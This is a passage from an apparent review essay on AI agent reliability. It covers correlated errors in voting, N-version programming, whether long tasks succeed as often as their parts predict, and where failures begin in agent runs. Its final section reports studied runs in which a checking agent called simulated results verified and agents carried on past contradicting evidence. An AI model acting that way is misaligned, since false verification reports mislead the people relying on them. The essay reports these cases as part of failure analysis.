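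The data provide little evidence about whether such a cause exists. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's came from three others. With seven substances, their failures would fall on different substances 4/7 of the time by chance alone. If Gemini's difficult substance had been one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed at least seven times.

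Running a model ten times on one substance provides less evidence than testing it on ten substances. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range widened to 0.4–34% for GPT-5-mini and 5–41% for the vote, too wide to tell which is better. The nine substances were also not a random sample, and the models may have remembered some of the classifications from training.

### The Six Sigma Agent and a correlation of 0.99

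Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose giving each step of a task to several agents and accepting the majority answer. They aim for at most 3.4 errors per million steps, the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing. They say that with 11 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 between the agents' errors. This can't be right, because at that correlation the agents are nearly always right or wrong together, so the majority answer would be wrong almost 5% of the time, about as often as a single agent's.

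The error is in the algebra. Patel and colleagues assume that with probability ρ all agents share the same outcome, and that otherwise they err independently. If each agent errs with probability q, and a vote of independent agents errs with probability P_ind, this gives the bound

P(vote is wrong) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × q

Setting the right-hand side equal to the target, T, and solving for ρ gives the largest correlation that meets the target:

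ρ = (T − P_ind) / (q − P_ind)

The paper instead gives (q − T) / (q − P_ind), which equals 1 − ρ, the share of cases in which the agents must be independent.

For 11 agents, P_ind is 5.8 per million, which exceeds the target of 3.4, so the bound allows no correlation. According to the paper, 13 agents are necessary at this error rate, even if they are independent. For 13 agents, P_ind is about 1.0 per million, and the largest correlation allowed is 0.00005. Even with an unlimited number of agents, the largest correlation allowed is only 0.00007.

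Patel and colleagues themselves report much higher correlations: 0.42 for repeated answers from one model, 0.18 when they varied the randomness of its output, and about 0.08 for models from different families. At a correlation of 0.08, the bound is 0.5% for five agents and 0.4%, or about 4,000 errors per million steps, for 13 agents, so the extra eight agents help very little. Voting would still reduce errors by a factor of about 12 compared with a single agent, but the paper reports a factor of 14,700.

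The paper also reports that the system reached 3.4 errors per million in three business applications. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.08 only if shared errors rarely affect a majority of the agents, a condition that contradicts the model behind the bound. As with chains, a pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often errors affect a majority. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* considers agents that fail 5.5% of the time with a correlation of 0.12. If shared causes make all agents fail together, a large vote fails 0.7% of the time, but other patterns with the same correlation can produce failure rates from nearly zero to 3.1%. Confirming a rate of 3.4 per million directly would require checking several million steps. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share.

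### Where the analogy strains

Even the nuclear industry struggles to find enough data on common-cause failures. Ma and colleagues count 164 such events at US plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they warn that the shortage may require new methods. The regulator pools 15 years of records for its estimates. AI developers have no comparable records, and they replace their models too often to build them up. A beta factor measured for one model may not hold for its successor, which could misread fewer goals but still lack the same permissions.

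Developers have one advantage over nuclear engineers because they can run an agent hundreds of times and record every action. They can also create a shared cause on purpose, for example by removing a permission, and count the steps that fail. But repeated runs of one task reveal only the causes that arise in that task. The alpha-factor and shock models also require a count of how many failures a shared cause produces. Engineers can get that count by inspecting every pump in an affected group, but when an agent's run ends at its first fatal error, nobody learns how many later steps would have failed.

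The alpha-factor formula also treats steps as interchangeable, with every pair equally likely to fail together. But two steps that use the same file have more in common than two that don't, and a false belief can harm only the steps that follow it. Standard methods for unequal components offer limited help. Rausand and Lundteigen describe using the geometric mean of the components' failure rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates differ by more than about a factor of ten. In a task with one bottleneck step, the steps' failure rates can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

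Software also differs from pumps in that it doesn't wear out. It fails when an input exposes a flaw, and every copy given that input may fail. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, a study of digital controls for nuclear plants, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish defects within the software from misleading or incorrect inputs. They also note that the nuclear industry has no agreed method for modelling software reliability.

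For a digital fault that can disable several systems, Ma and colleagues recommend modelling the dependence explicitly rather than using a general factor to account for it. The same approach works for some shared causes in AI runs. Suppose 30% of tasks require a database and, independently, the agent lacks permission to use it in 2% of runs. The missing permission alone then causes 0.6% of runs to fail. This calculation needs no beta factor, and it shows how much the developer would gain by fixing the permission. Misread goals are harder to model explicitly because their probability depends on the wording of each task and the AI model used.

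## How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models make the same mistakes much more often than they would if their errors were independent, which limits how much a developer can gain by repeating a step or taking a vote on it. Suppose an agent gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time, so it finishes the task 0.6% of the time. Trying each step three times and keeping the majority answer raises its success rate to 48% if the attempts fail independently, but leaves it at 0.6% if the three attempts at a step always succeed or fail together.

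### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the method's central assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a Pascal program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 test cases, each program ran on a million random ones. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

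In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that a few kinds of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures. They doubted that minor changes in the programmers' working conditions would have prevented those failures.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two separately written programs then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

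P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The programs fail independently overall only if every input is equally hard, so that the variance is zero.

Eckhardt and Lee also derived a condition for several versions to be better than one. The condition is needed because voting makes failure more likely on some inputs. If three programs vote and all wrong programs give the same wrong output, the vote fails on input x with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is less than θ when θ is below one half and more than θ when it is above, so voting increases failures on inputs that most programs get wrong. In each row of this table, a single program fails 5% of the time on average.

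| How failures are spread over inputs | Two programs both fail | Vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% failure rate on every input | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 20% failure rate on a quarter of inputs | 1% | 2.6% |
| 50% failure rate on a tenth of inputs | 2.5% | 5% |
| 80% failure rate on a sixteenth of inputs | 4% | 5.6% |

The same formulas apply when one model attempts a step several times, with θ as that model's failure rate at the step.

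### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write programs to Knight and Leveson's specification, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently. The overlap is greater than this comparison suggests, because about 85 of the expected 115 come from one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Within each language, shared failures were 17 to 155 times as common as expected.

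The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle contains them, so the programs sometimes wrongly reported that the points did not fit. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, although none of OpenAI's Codex programs failed at all.

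Majority votes of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. One very poor program, which two better ones can easily outvote, accounts for more than half of the 387. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures. The share with no failures was 56% for single programs and 68% for triples.

The published totals match a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, which may explain why the remaining triples failed. Any triple with at least two of the 18 would then fail on all 419. There are 5,406 such triples, which would account for nearly all of the 5,452 that ever failed. If the 18 programs had failed independently at the same rate, a vote of three of them would have failed on about one input in two million. The acceptance tests were also unlikely to catch the fault, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million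 has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues see the fall in average failures as strong evidence that voting is useful in practice. Voting does help a developer who can't tell good programs from bad ones, but a developer who can find the geometry mistake would gain more by correcting it.

### Repeating one model or combining several

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers more varied problems. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 contest problems, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72% did.

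A vote of three raised average reliability from 88% to 90%, and a vote of five raised it to 91%. The table compares these gains with those expected if errors were independent.

| Programs in the vote | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% | 44% |
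| All from the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Repeated attempts by one model therefore achieve only about a quarter of the gain expected if errors were independent. Changing the prompt barely helps. Using different models helps more, but including weaker models reduces the benefit. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, reached 97% reliability, while GPT-OSS-120B alone reached 98%.

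The calculation treats all the tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the overlap comes from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The vote still fails whenever most of its members do, whatever the reason. Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same fault. On one problem, about whether values on a grid connect, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of the layout.

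The 12 models did not include the largest models of 2026, and it is unclear whether errors become more alike as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, cites a study of more than 350 models that found errors became more correlated as accuracy rose. That study used multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, so the two findings may not conflict.

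Chen also compared repeated answers with answers from different models. Six models of similar accuracy had an error correlation of 0.42 with one another, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. A vote among three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three repeated answers. But when Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, votes among three models were less accurate on average than the best model in each group, by 10 percentage points on a hard set of questions and 2 on an easier one.

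### Problems that all 67 models missed

Chen then looked for problems that no model could solve. The study covered 67 models from 21 providers and 330 problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics. All 67 models missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, including voting, will get these problems wrong.

The overlap between pairs of models predicts a much lower figure. Chen calculated it by giving each model a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem, with a low score meaning a wrong answer. The correlations between scores matched how often pairs of models failed together. Using one average correlation for all pairs, Chen predicted that all the models would miss the same 2.1% of problems. Using a separate correlation for each pair raised the prediction to 2.3%.

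The excess over the prediction is a common-mode residue, meaning failures shared by the whole group that pairwise overlap doesn't explain. An all-or-nothing shared cause, as in the beta-factor model, would leave such a residue. If every model misses the same 5% of problems and independently misses 20% of the rest, two models both miss 8.8% of problems, and ten models all miss 5.0%. If failures instead depend on hidden scores, the share of problems that all models miss keeps falling towards zero as models are added, unless the scores are perfectly correlated. In Chen's data, the actual rate matched the prediction for two models and was 2.5 times the prediction for 67 models.

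These estimates are rough because they rest on only seventeen problems. The 95% interval for the share that all models miss is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio to the prediction is 1.7 to 3.4. Because the ratio's interval is entirely above 1, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the overlap in failures may also come from marking errors. If a reference answer is wrong, or the grading program rejects a correct answer written in an unusual form, every model counts as wrong. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for 2026 models on school-level competition problems. Marking errors are less likely in Chen's programming results, because the grader ran each program against tests that a reference solution had passed. In those results, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%), about three times the predicted rate (90% interval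 1.5 to 6.2 times).

Multiple-choice tests can hide shared gaps in knowledge. At least one of 52 models answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly. Luck alone could explain this, because if all 52 guessed among four options, they would all miss a question only about three times in ten million. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model missed the same 10 (12.7%). Steps in agent tasks rarely come with a short list of options, so the results without options are probably the better guide.

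### A million steps without an error

These shared failures seem hard to reconcile with *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which relied on voting to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle had 20 disks and took 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions, which the program passed to the next call.

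For every move, the program collected answers until one of them led by three votes. If each answer is correct with probability p and all wrong answers agree, the correct one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a single answer per move leaves practically no chance of a perfect run. A required lead of two votes gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead needs to grow only as the logarithm of the number of moves, so the method remains affordable for very long tasks.

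The formula assumes that errors vary from one attempt to the next. To check this, the team ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. This happened more often because a few moves were unusually hard. The program discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced repeated errors more than repairing their format did. A confused model tended to repeat the same reasoning, and about 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong.

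One move took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers for this move, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These answers gave the same wrong move but recorded the resulting positions differently, so the program counted them as separate candidates, which split the votes for the wrong move.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The supplied strategy allows exactly one correct next move for each position and previous move, so the program can compare answers by exact matching. A few short lists describe the whole position, and the model needs no history beyond the previous move. The error rate barely changed as the number of disks grew. The team also knew the correct answer for every position, so it could measure the error rate before paying for the full run. GPT-4.1-mini was capable of practically every move and made only occasional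 mistakes.

### Less regular tasks

Attempts to extend the method have so far used puzzles or similar problems. In a preliminary experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, agents split multiplication problems into smaller ones, voting on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit multiplications tested and about 95% of the six-digit ones. A later paper, *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), used the Tower of Hanoi again.

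Pushkin and Abbé improved on ordinary voting in Checkers Jumping, the puzzle in which it could not fix a few hard moves. When repeated answers to a move disagree, their program has the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The program then chooses the disputed move by a vote among these sequences. For o4-mini, this raised the success rate from 16% to 56% with 12 pieces a side and from 0% to 76% with 13, but used more than four times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

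The method works because a different starting point can change the error. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. But if all the first answers agree, the program accepts them without checking further. With 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2's first answers agreed on a wrong answer so often that the researchers raised the number of first answers from 17 to 70.

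Both puzzles have a known strategy, but in most software work, nobody knows the correct next step in advance and many different steps are acceptable, so a program can't just count matching answers.

### Which errors does voting remove?

Voting removes slips, which vary from one attempt to the next. It leaves errors that come from something all the attempts share, such as a gap in knowledge or an ambiguous instruction. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification did not make clear which of two methods the program should use to measure an angle. The methods are mathematically equivalent, but the rule for comparing numbers made their results differ in very close cases. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro were counted as wrong because they used a different method from the reference program. A clearer specification can show which method the customer wanted, which more votes can't do.

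Long tasks usually contain both kinds of error. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a slip on each of 99 steps and misunderstands one further step 80% of the time. The table shows the effect of voting on every step.

| Attempts per step | All 99 ordinary steps succeed | Misunderstood step succeeds | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 20% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 97% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| 11 | Nearly 100% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

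Three attempts help slightly, because the gain from removing slips is larger than the loss on the misunderstood step. With eleven attempts, the task is less likely to succeed than with one, because the wrong answer on that step nearly always wins.

Voting also changes how much a better model helps on a hard step. When a model gets the step right about half the time, improving the model raises the success rate of a vote of three attempts 1.5 times as fast as that of a single attempt, and a vote of eleven 2.7 times as fast. An agent that votes on every step may therefore fail a task almost every time until its model gets the hardest step right about half the time, and then improve quickly.

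## Do long tasks succeed as often as their parts predict?

In the most direct test so far, chains of 20 subtasks succeeded nearly twice as often as the product rule predicts. Much of that gap may exist because the grader skipped many of the subtasks in a chain. In tests where every part was graded, whole tasks have succeeded about as often as predicted, or somewhat less often.

Some papers assume an answer without testing it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents using business software, calls near-zero success "a mathematical inevitability" for tasks with 10 to 20 checkpoints when agents pass each one well under 95% of the time. At 80% per checkpoint, the product rule gives a 1% success rate for 20 checkpoints. But if the failures cluster in the same runs, the rate could be as high as 80%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, concludes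 that competence at sub-skills does not reliably add up to success on whole tasks. To check such claims, researchers have to run the same agent on both the parts and the whole task.

### Chains of 20 API subtasks

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) did this with tasks in which an agent calls web APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data and commands. They generated 13 "worlds", each a simulated service with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. A subtask starts with something broken, such as a nightly download that fails because an access token has expired. The agent then has to renew the token, fetch the latest reading and report it with its reference number.

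Each subtask also exists as a separate task. A chain of length k starts at the beginning of the storyline and asks for the result of subtask k. To pass, a run has to satisfy a state check, which confirms that the agent's calls fetched the right data, and an answer check, which compares the reported answer with the correct one field by field. Nineteen models attempted each of the 467 tasks five times. (Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* has since grown to 24 models.)

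The models passed 92.9% of single subtasks. Eleven worlds have the full 20 subtasks, and in two of them no model ever passed the full chain. In the other nine, the models passed 74.4% of full-chain runs, compared with the 41.4% predicted by multiplying each model's separate success rates on the subtasks of each world. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were almost identical, at about 84%, although large differences in individual worlds cancelled out.

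The prediction assumes an agent has to pass all 20 subtasks, but the grader checks only the answer and state for the last subtask, plus any earlier state that a later subtask depends on. Such dependencies are rare by design. Successful runs used a median of 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks, so agents evidently skipped some of the work. A chain also requires only one reported answer, while the product rule counts the risk of a reporting error 20 times.

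These differences could account for the whole gap. A prediction of 41.4% for 20 subtasks corresponds to about 95.7% per subtask, and seven subtasks at that rate would all succeed 73% of the time. The chains therefore succeeded about as often as if only seven of their subtasks had to succeed. Wan and colleagues also suggest another cause, which is that a model that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle its later ones, and this correlation raises a chain's success rate. They do not measure how much each cause contributes.

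### Two nearly hopeless worlds and seven easy ones

The average of 74.4% doesn't describe any of the nine worlds well. The published rates for individual worlds give the following split.

| World | Runs passed | Success rate | Failed runs in which only the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| w05 | 4 of 95 | 4% | 90 of 91 |
| w01 | 17 of 95 | 18% | 77 of 78 |
| The other seven | 615 of 665 | 92% | 2 of 50 |

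In seven of the nine worlds, a 20-subtask chain succeeded about as often as a single subtask did on average. Nearly all of the fall from 93% to 74% comes from the other two worlds. Results for ten-subtask chains suggest a similar split. Nine of the 19 models scored exactly 75% on those chains, and none scored higher. A model would score 75% if it passed nine of the 12 worlds every time and never passed the other three.

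Wan and colleagues do not publish the product rule's prediction for each world, but the average for the seven easy worlds can't be above 53%, and it would be that high only if the predictions for both w05 and w01 were zero. So chains in the easy worlds succeeded, on average, at least 39 percentage points more often than the product rule predicts.

The split also changes how to interpret one of the benchmark's main findings. In 77% of the failed runs in the nine worlds, the agent reached the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer, or none. Of these 169 runs, 167 come from w05 and w01, so a hard or unclear reporting step in those two worlds is a more likely explanation than agents losing track of the task at the end of a long chain. If models also fail the same last subtasks when they attempt them alone, the length of the chain has little effect on these failures.

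Of the 226 chains of all lengths, 18 were not passed by any model, and 17 of those are in the two worlds left out above. For each of these chains, the grader checks intermediate steps that the instruction doesn't mention. A reference solution passes, so the chains are solvable, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the instructions are at fault or the models are too weak. They included a subtask only if a test model solved it in at least three of ten attempts, but they did not apply this test to whole chains.

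Leaving out chains because every model failed them makes long tasks look easier. Adding back the two worlds left out for this reason lowers success on 20-subtask chains from 74.4% to 60.9%. That is still higher than the product rule could predict. Even if the rule predicted 100% success in both of those worlds, its average over all eleven would be 52%.

### The experiments in *Beyond pass@1*

Khanal and colleagues made a sign error in their derivation, but their experiments could still show that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four equal groups by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 to 120 minutes) and very long (over 120 minutes). Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two agent programs,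 for 23,392 runs in total. With the simpler program, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

They predict success rates by treating a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. They cite two models that did worse than predicted, Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. The table applies their rule for long tasks to all ten models.

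| Model | Short tasks | Prediction for long tasks | Actual result on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
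| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than predicted, though some by less than the margin of error. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse. The long-task result also depends on how many short tasks a long one is counted as. Four is reasonable if length is measured in tool calls, since a typical short software task takes 4 to 6 calls and a long one takes 15 to 25. But long tasks take people at least six times as long as short ones, and with a factor of six, all ten models did better than predicted.

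This isn't a real test of the product rule, whatever factor is used, because the long tasks aren't made up of the short ones. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. The average partial-credit score for document processing fell only from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones, while in software engineering it fell from 0.90 to 0.44. Every run also had the same limits on steps and on the amount of text the model could read, and long tasks are more likely to reach those limits.

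For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed one subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues see this as further evidence of persistent errors, but an agent working on its first subtask has no earlier subtasks to carry errors over from. More likely, the longer tasks were harder from the start, or the agent ran into a limit.

They also advise developers to split long tasks into short segments, and estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, which is its rate on short tasks. But they don't account for the fact that every segment must succeed. With four independent segments at 92.9% each, the whole task would succeed only about 74% of the time, which is lower than the 79.8% without splitting. Splitting helps if the agent can detect a failed segment and retry it.

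### Other tests of parts and wholes

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, mostly of three bugs, in which successive fixes touch the same code. It tested seven models, each with three ways of managing its context. In one condition, an agent began work on each bug with code in which all the earlier bugs had been fixed correctly. In another, it had to build on its own earlier fixes.

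Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they built on their own work. But the share of chains in which they fixed every bug fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. The 20.0% serves as a matched prediction, since it is the share of chains in which separate attempts at all the bugs succeeded. Building on their own fixes made little difference to this measure because a bad fix does most of its damage in chains that have already failed. Multiplying the 36.5% would give about 5% for a typical chain, far below the actual 17.0%. (The chains are easier than average, as Jin and colleagues kept only those in which another model could fix more than half the bugs from correct code.)

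Starting from an agent's own work had an even larger effect in *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 98 stages of development in seven software projects. Agents scored above 80% when they started each stage from correct code, but at most 38% when they built on their own work. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. These figures are average partial-credit scores for single stages, though, so they don't show how often an agent would complete a whole sequence or how that compares with the product rule.

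Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *ChainWorld*, joined existing desktop tasks into 347 chains of two to four and kept each task's original grader. When agents received the tasks one at a time, GPT-5.5 passed 63% of tasks and 31% of whole chains, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50% of tasks and 17% of chains. Multiplying the task rates along each chain predicts chain pass rates of about 27% and 15%, so the product rule works fairly well here. However, the study measured task rates only within the chains and did not run the same tasks alone, so it can't show whether chaining made them harder.

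A subtask can also succeed but leave the next one harder to complete. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) describes a robot that must walk through a door and then go to an object. Its success rates on the separate tasks predict 89% for the pair, but in simulation it completed both in only 71% of runs. It got through the door in 85% of runs and reached the object in 83% of those. Depending on the door's position, the robot came out facing different ways, and sometimes the object was out of its view.

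*CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can work out how a program's running time grows with the size of its input, for programs of one to ten stages. GPT-5.6-Sol was right 68.8% of the time for one stage and 35.0% for ten, above the 2.4% that the product rule predicts for ten. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% for one stage to 3.8% for two, below the predicted 29%. Almost all of its failures were timeouts, because it had the same budget for two stages as for one.

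| Test | What the grader checks | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 20 subtasks | The last subtask and some earlier states | 41% | 74% |
| *CodeWalk*, GPT-5.6-Sol, ten stages | One final answer | 2.4% | 35% |
| *CodeWalk*, Qwen3.5-9B, two stages | One final answer | 29% | 4% |
| Jin and colleagues, mostly three bugs | Every bug | 20% | 17% |
| *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, two subtasks | Both subtasks | 89% | 71% |

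Success rates are far above the product rule's prediction only in tests graded mainly on the end result. In those tests, a model can misjudge a stage without penalty, for example if another stage takes up nearly all of a program's running time. But the tests that grade every part also have much shorter chains. Since the API chains showed no gap at two subtasks either, chain length could explain the difference as well as grading does.

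### What a fair test needs

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a standard way to report such comparisons. They define the horizon residual as

Γ = ln(predicted success / actual success)

which is positive when the whole does worse than its parts predict. It is −0.59 for the API chains, 0.16 for the chains of bugs and 0.23 for the robot. A residual shows that the prediction failed but not why, and it depends on how the researchers divide the task and set up each part. Peng and colleagues compared nine earlier studies, not including the API benchmark, and found none that met all their requirements.

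The subtasks and the full chain should be graded the same way. If a chain's grader checks only seven subtasks, the prediction should multiply only those seven success rates. Otherwise, even small grading errors can distort the comparison. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct answers, it lowers a prediction based on 20 separately graded subtasks by a third, but lowers the success rate of a chain with one graded answer by only 2%.

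Later steps should also depend on earlier ones, or the chain is a collection of separate tasks. *HospitalBench* (2026), a set of simulated hospital chores, requires each step to use either the actual result of the step before or a fact the agent saw earlier. For instance, if a robot parks a trolley a few centimetres off its mark, it has to adjust every later grasp. *R-Horizon* (2025) creates dependence more simply, by making a number in each mathematics problem depend on the answer to the previous one. A chain counts as correct only if every answer is right.

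Researchers should multiply success rates within each task before averaging across tasks. Raising the API benchmark's overall rate of 92.9% to the 20th power gives 23%, compared with 41.4% when the calculation uses separate rates for each model and world. More than a third of the apparent excess over 23% would therefore come from mixing models and worlds of different difficulty. The *CodeWalk* figures in the table also average before multiplying, so the correct prediction for GPT-5.6-Sol is probably above 2.4%.

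The long task's budget also needs to match the combined budgets of its parts. Otherwise, an agent may do better on the separate parts because it has more time and text for each one. Siu and colleagues allowed 75 actions per task, so a chain of four tasks got 300.

Researchers need repeated runs to estimate the rates, but they shouldn't count a part as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an example with two independent parts that each succeed half the time. With two attempts at each part, each part is solved at least once 56% of the time. But with two attempts at the whole task, at least one attempt solves both parts only 44% of the time.

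The number of runs matters more as chains get longer, because errors in the estimated rates accumulate. If qᵢ is the success rate of part i and mᵢ is the number of runs used to estimate it, then Peng and colleagues give the variance of the predicted success rate's logarithm as approximately

Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ)

If 20 subtasks each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying their success rates predicts that the whole task will succeed 36% of the time. With five runs per subtask, the 95% interval for that prediction would be about 15% to 88%. With 100 runs per subtask, it would narrow to between 29% and 44%. However, running the same chains more often does not replace testing more chains. GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of its 55 runs on the full-length API chains, but these came from only 11 worlds, and the 90% interval is 45.5% to 90.9%.

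## Where in a run do failures begin?

Researchers often trace a failed run to an error in its first third. Fatal errors tend to come early even if every step carries the same risk, because a run that has already failed can't fail again later. The pattern therefore doesn't mean that early steps are riskier.

### Where a fault enters and where it shows

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failure that began long before its first sign. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building the site in the wrong directory. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there.

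Studies of failed runs look for three points:

- The origin is the step where the fault enters.
- The decisive step is the one whose correction would have saved the run.
- The symptom is the step where the failure shows.

The origin and the decisive step are often the same, as in this example. They can differ, for example when an agent writes a false assumption into its plan at step 1 and first acts on it at step 5. The fault enters at step 1, but correcting step 5 could still save the run.

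### Early faults in teams of agents

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. In those 88 runs, the fault originated at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run. The gap adds little information because the study defines the symptom as the final output or the end of the run, so an early fault must have a long gap.

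Most faults arose while agents were carrying out an action (34 runs) or planning (24). Another 13 arose when the team received its task, usually because a managing agent passed on a garbled or different version of it. Only one arose at final delivery. But the study records the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, so late faults are easy to miss. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent near the end. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

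In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure showed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were simulated and still reported the result as verified. But the sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which agents used such evidence to avoid failure.

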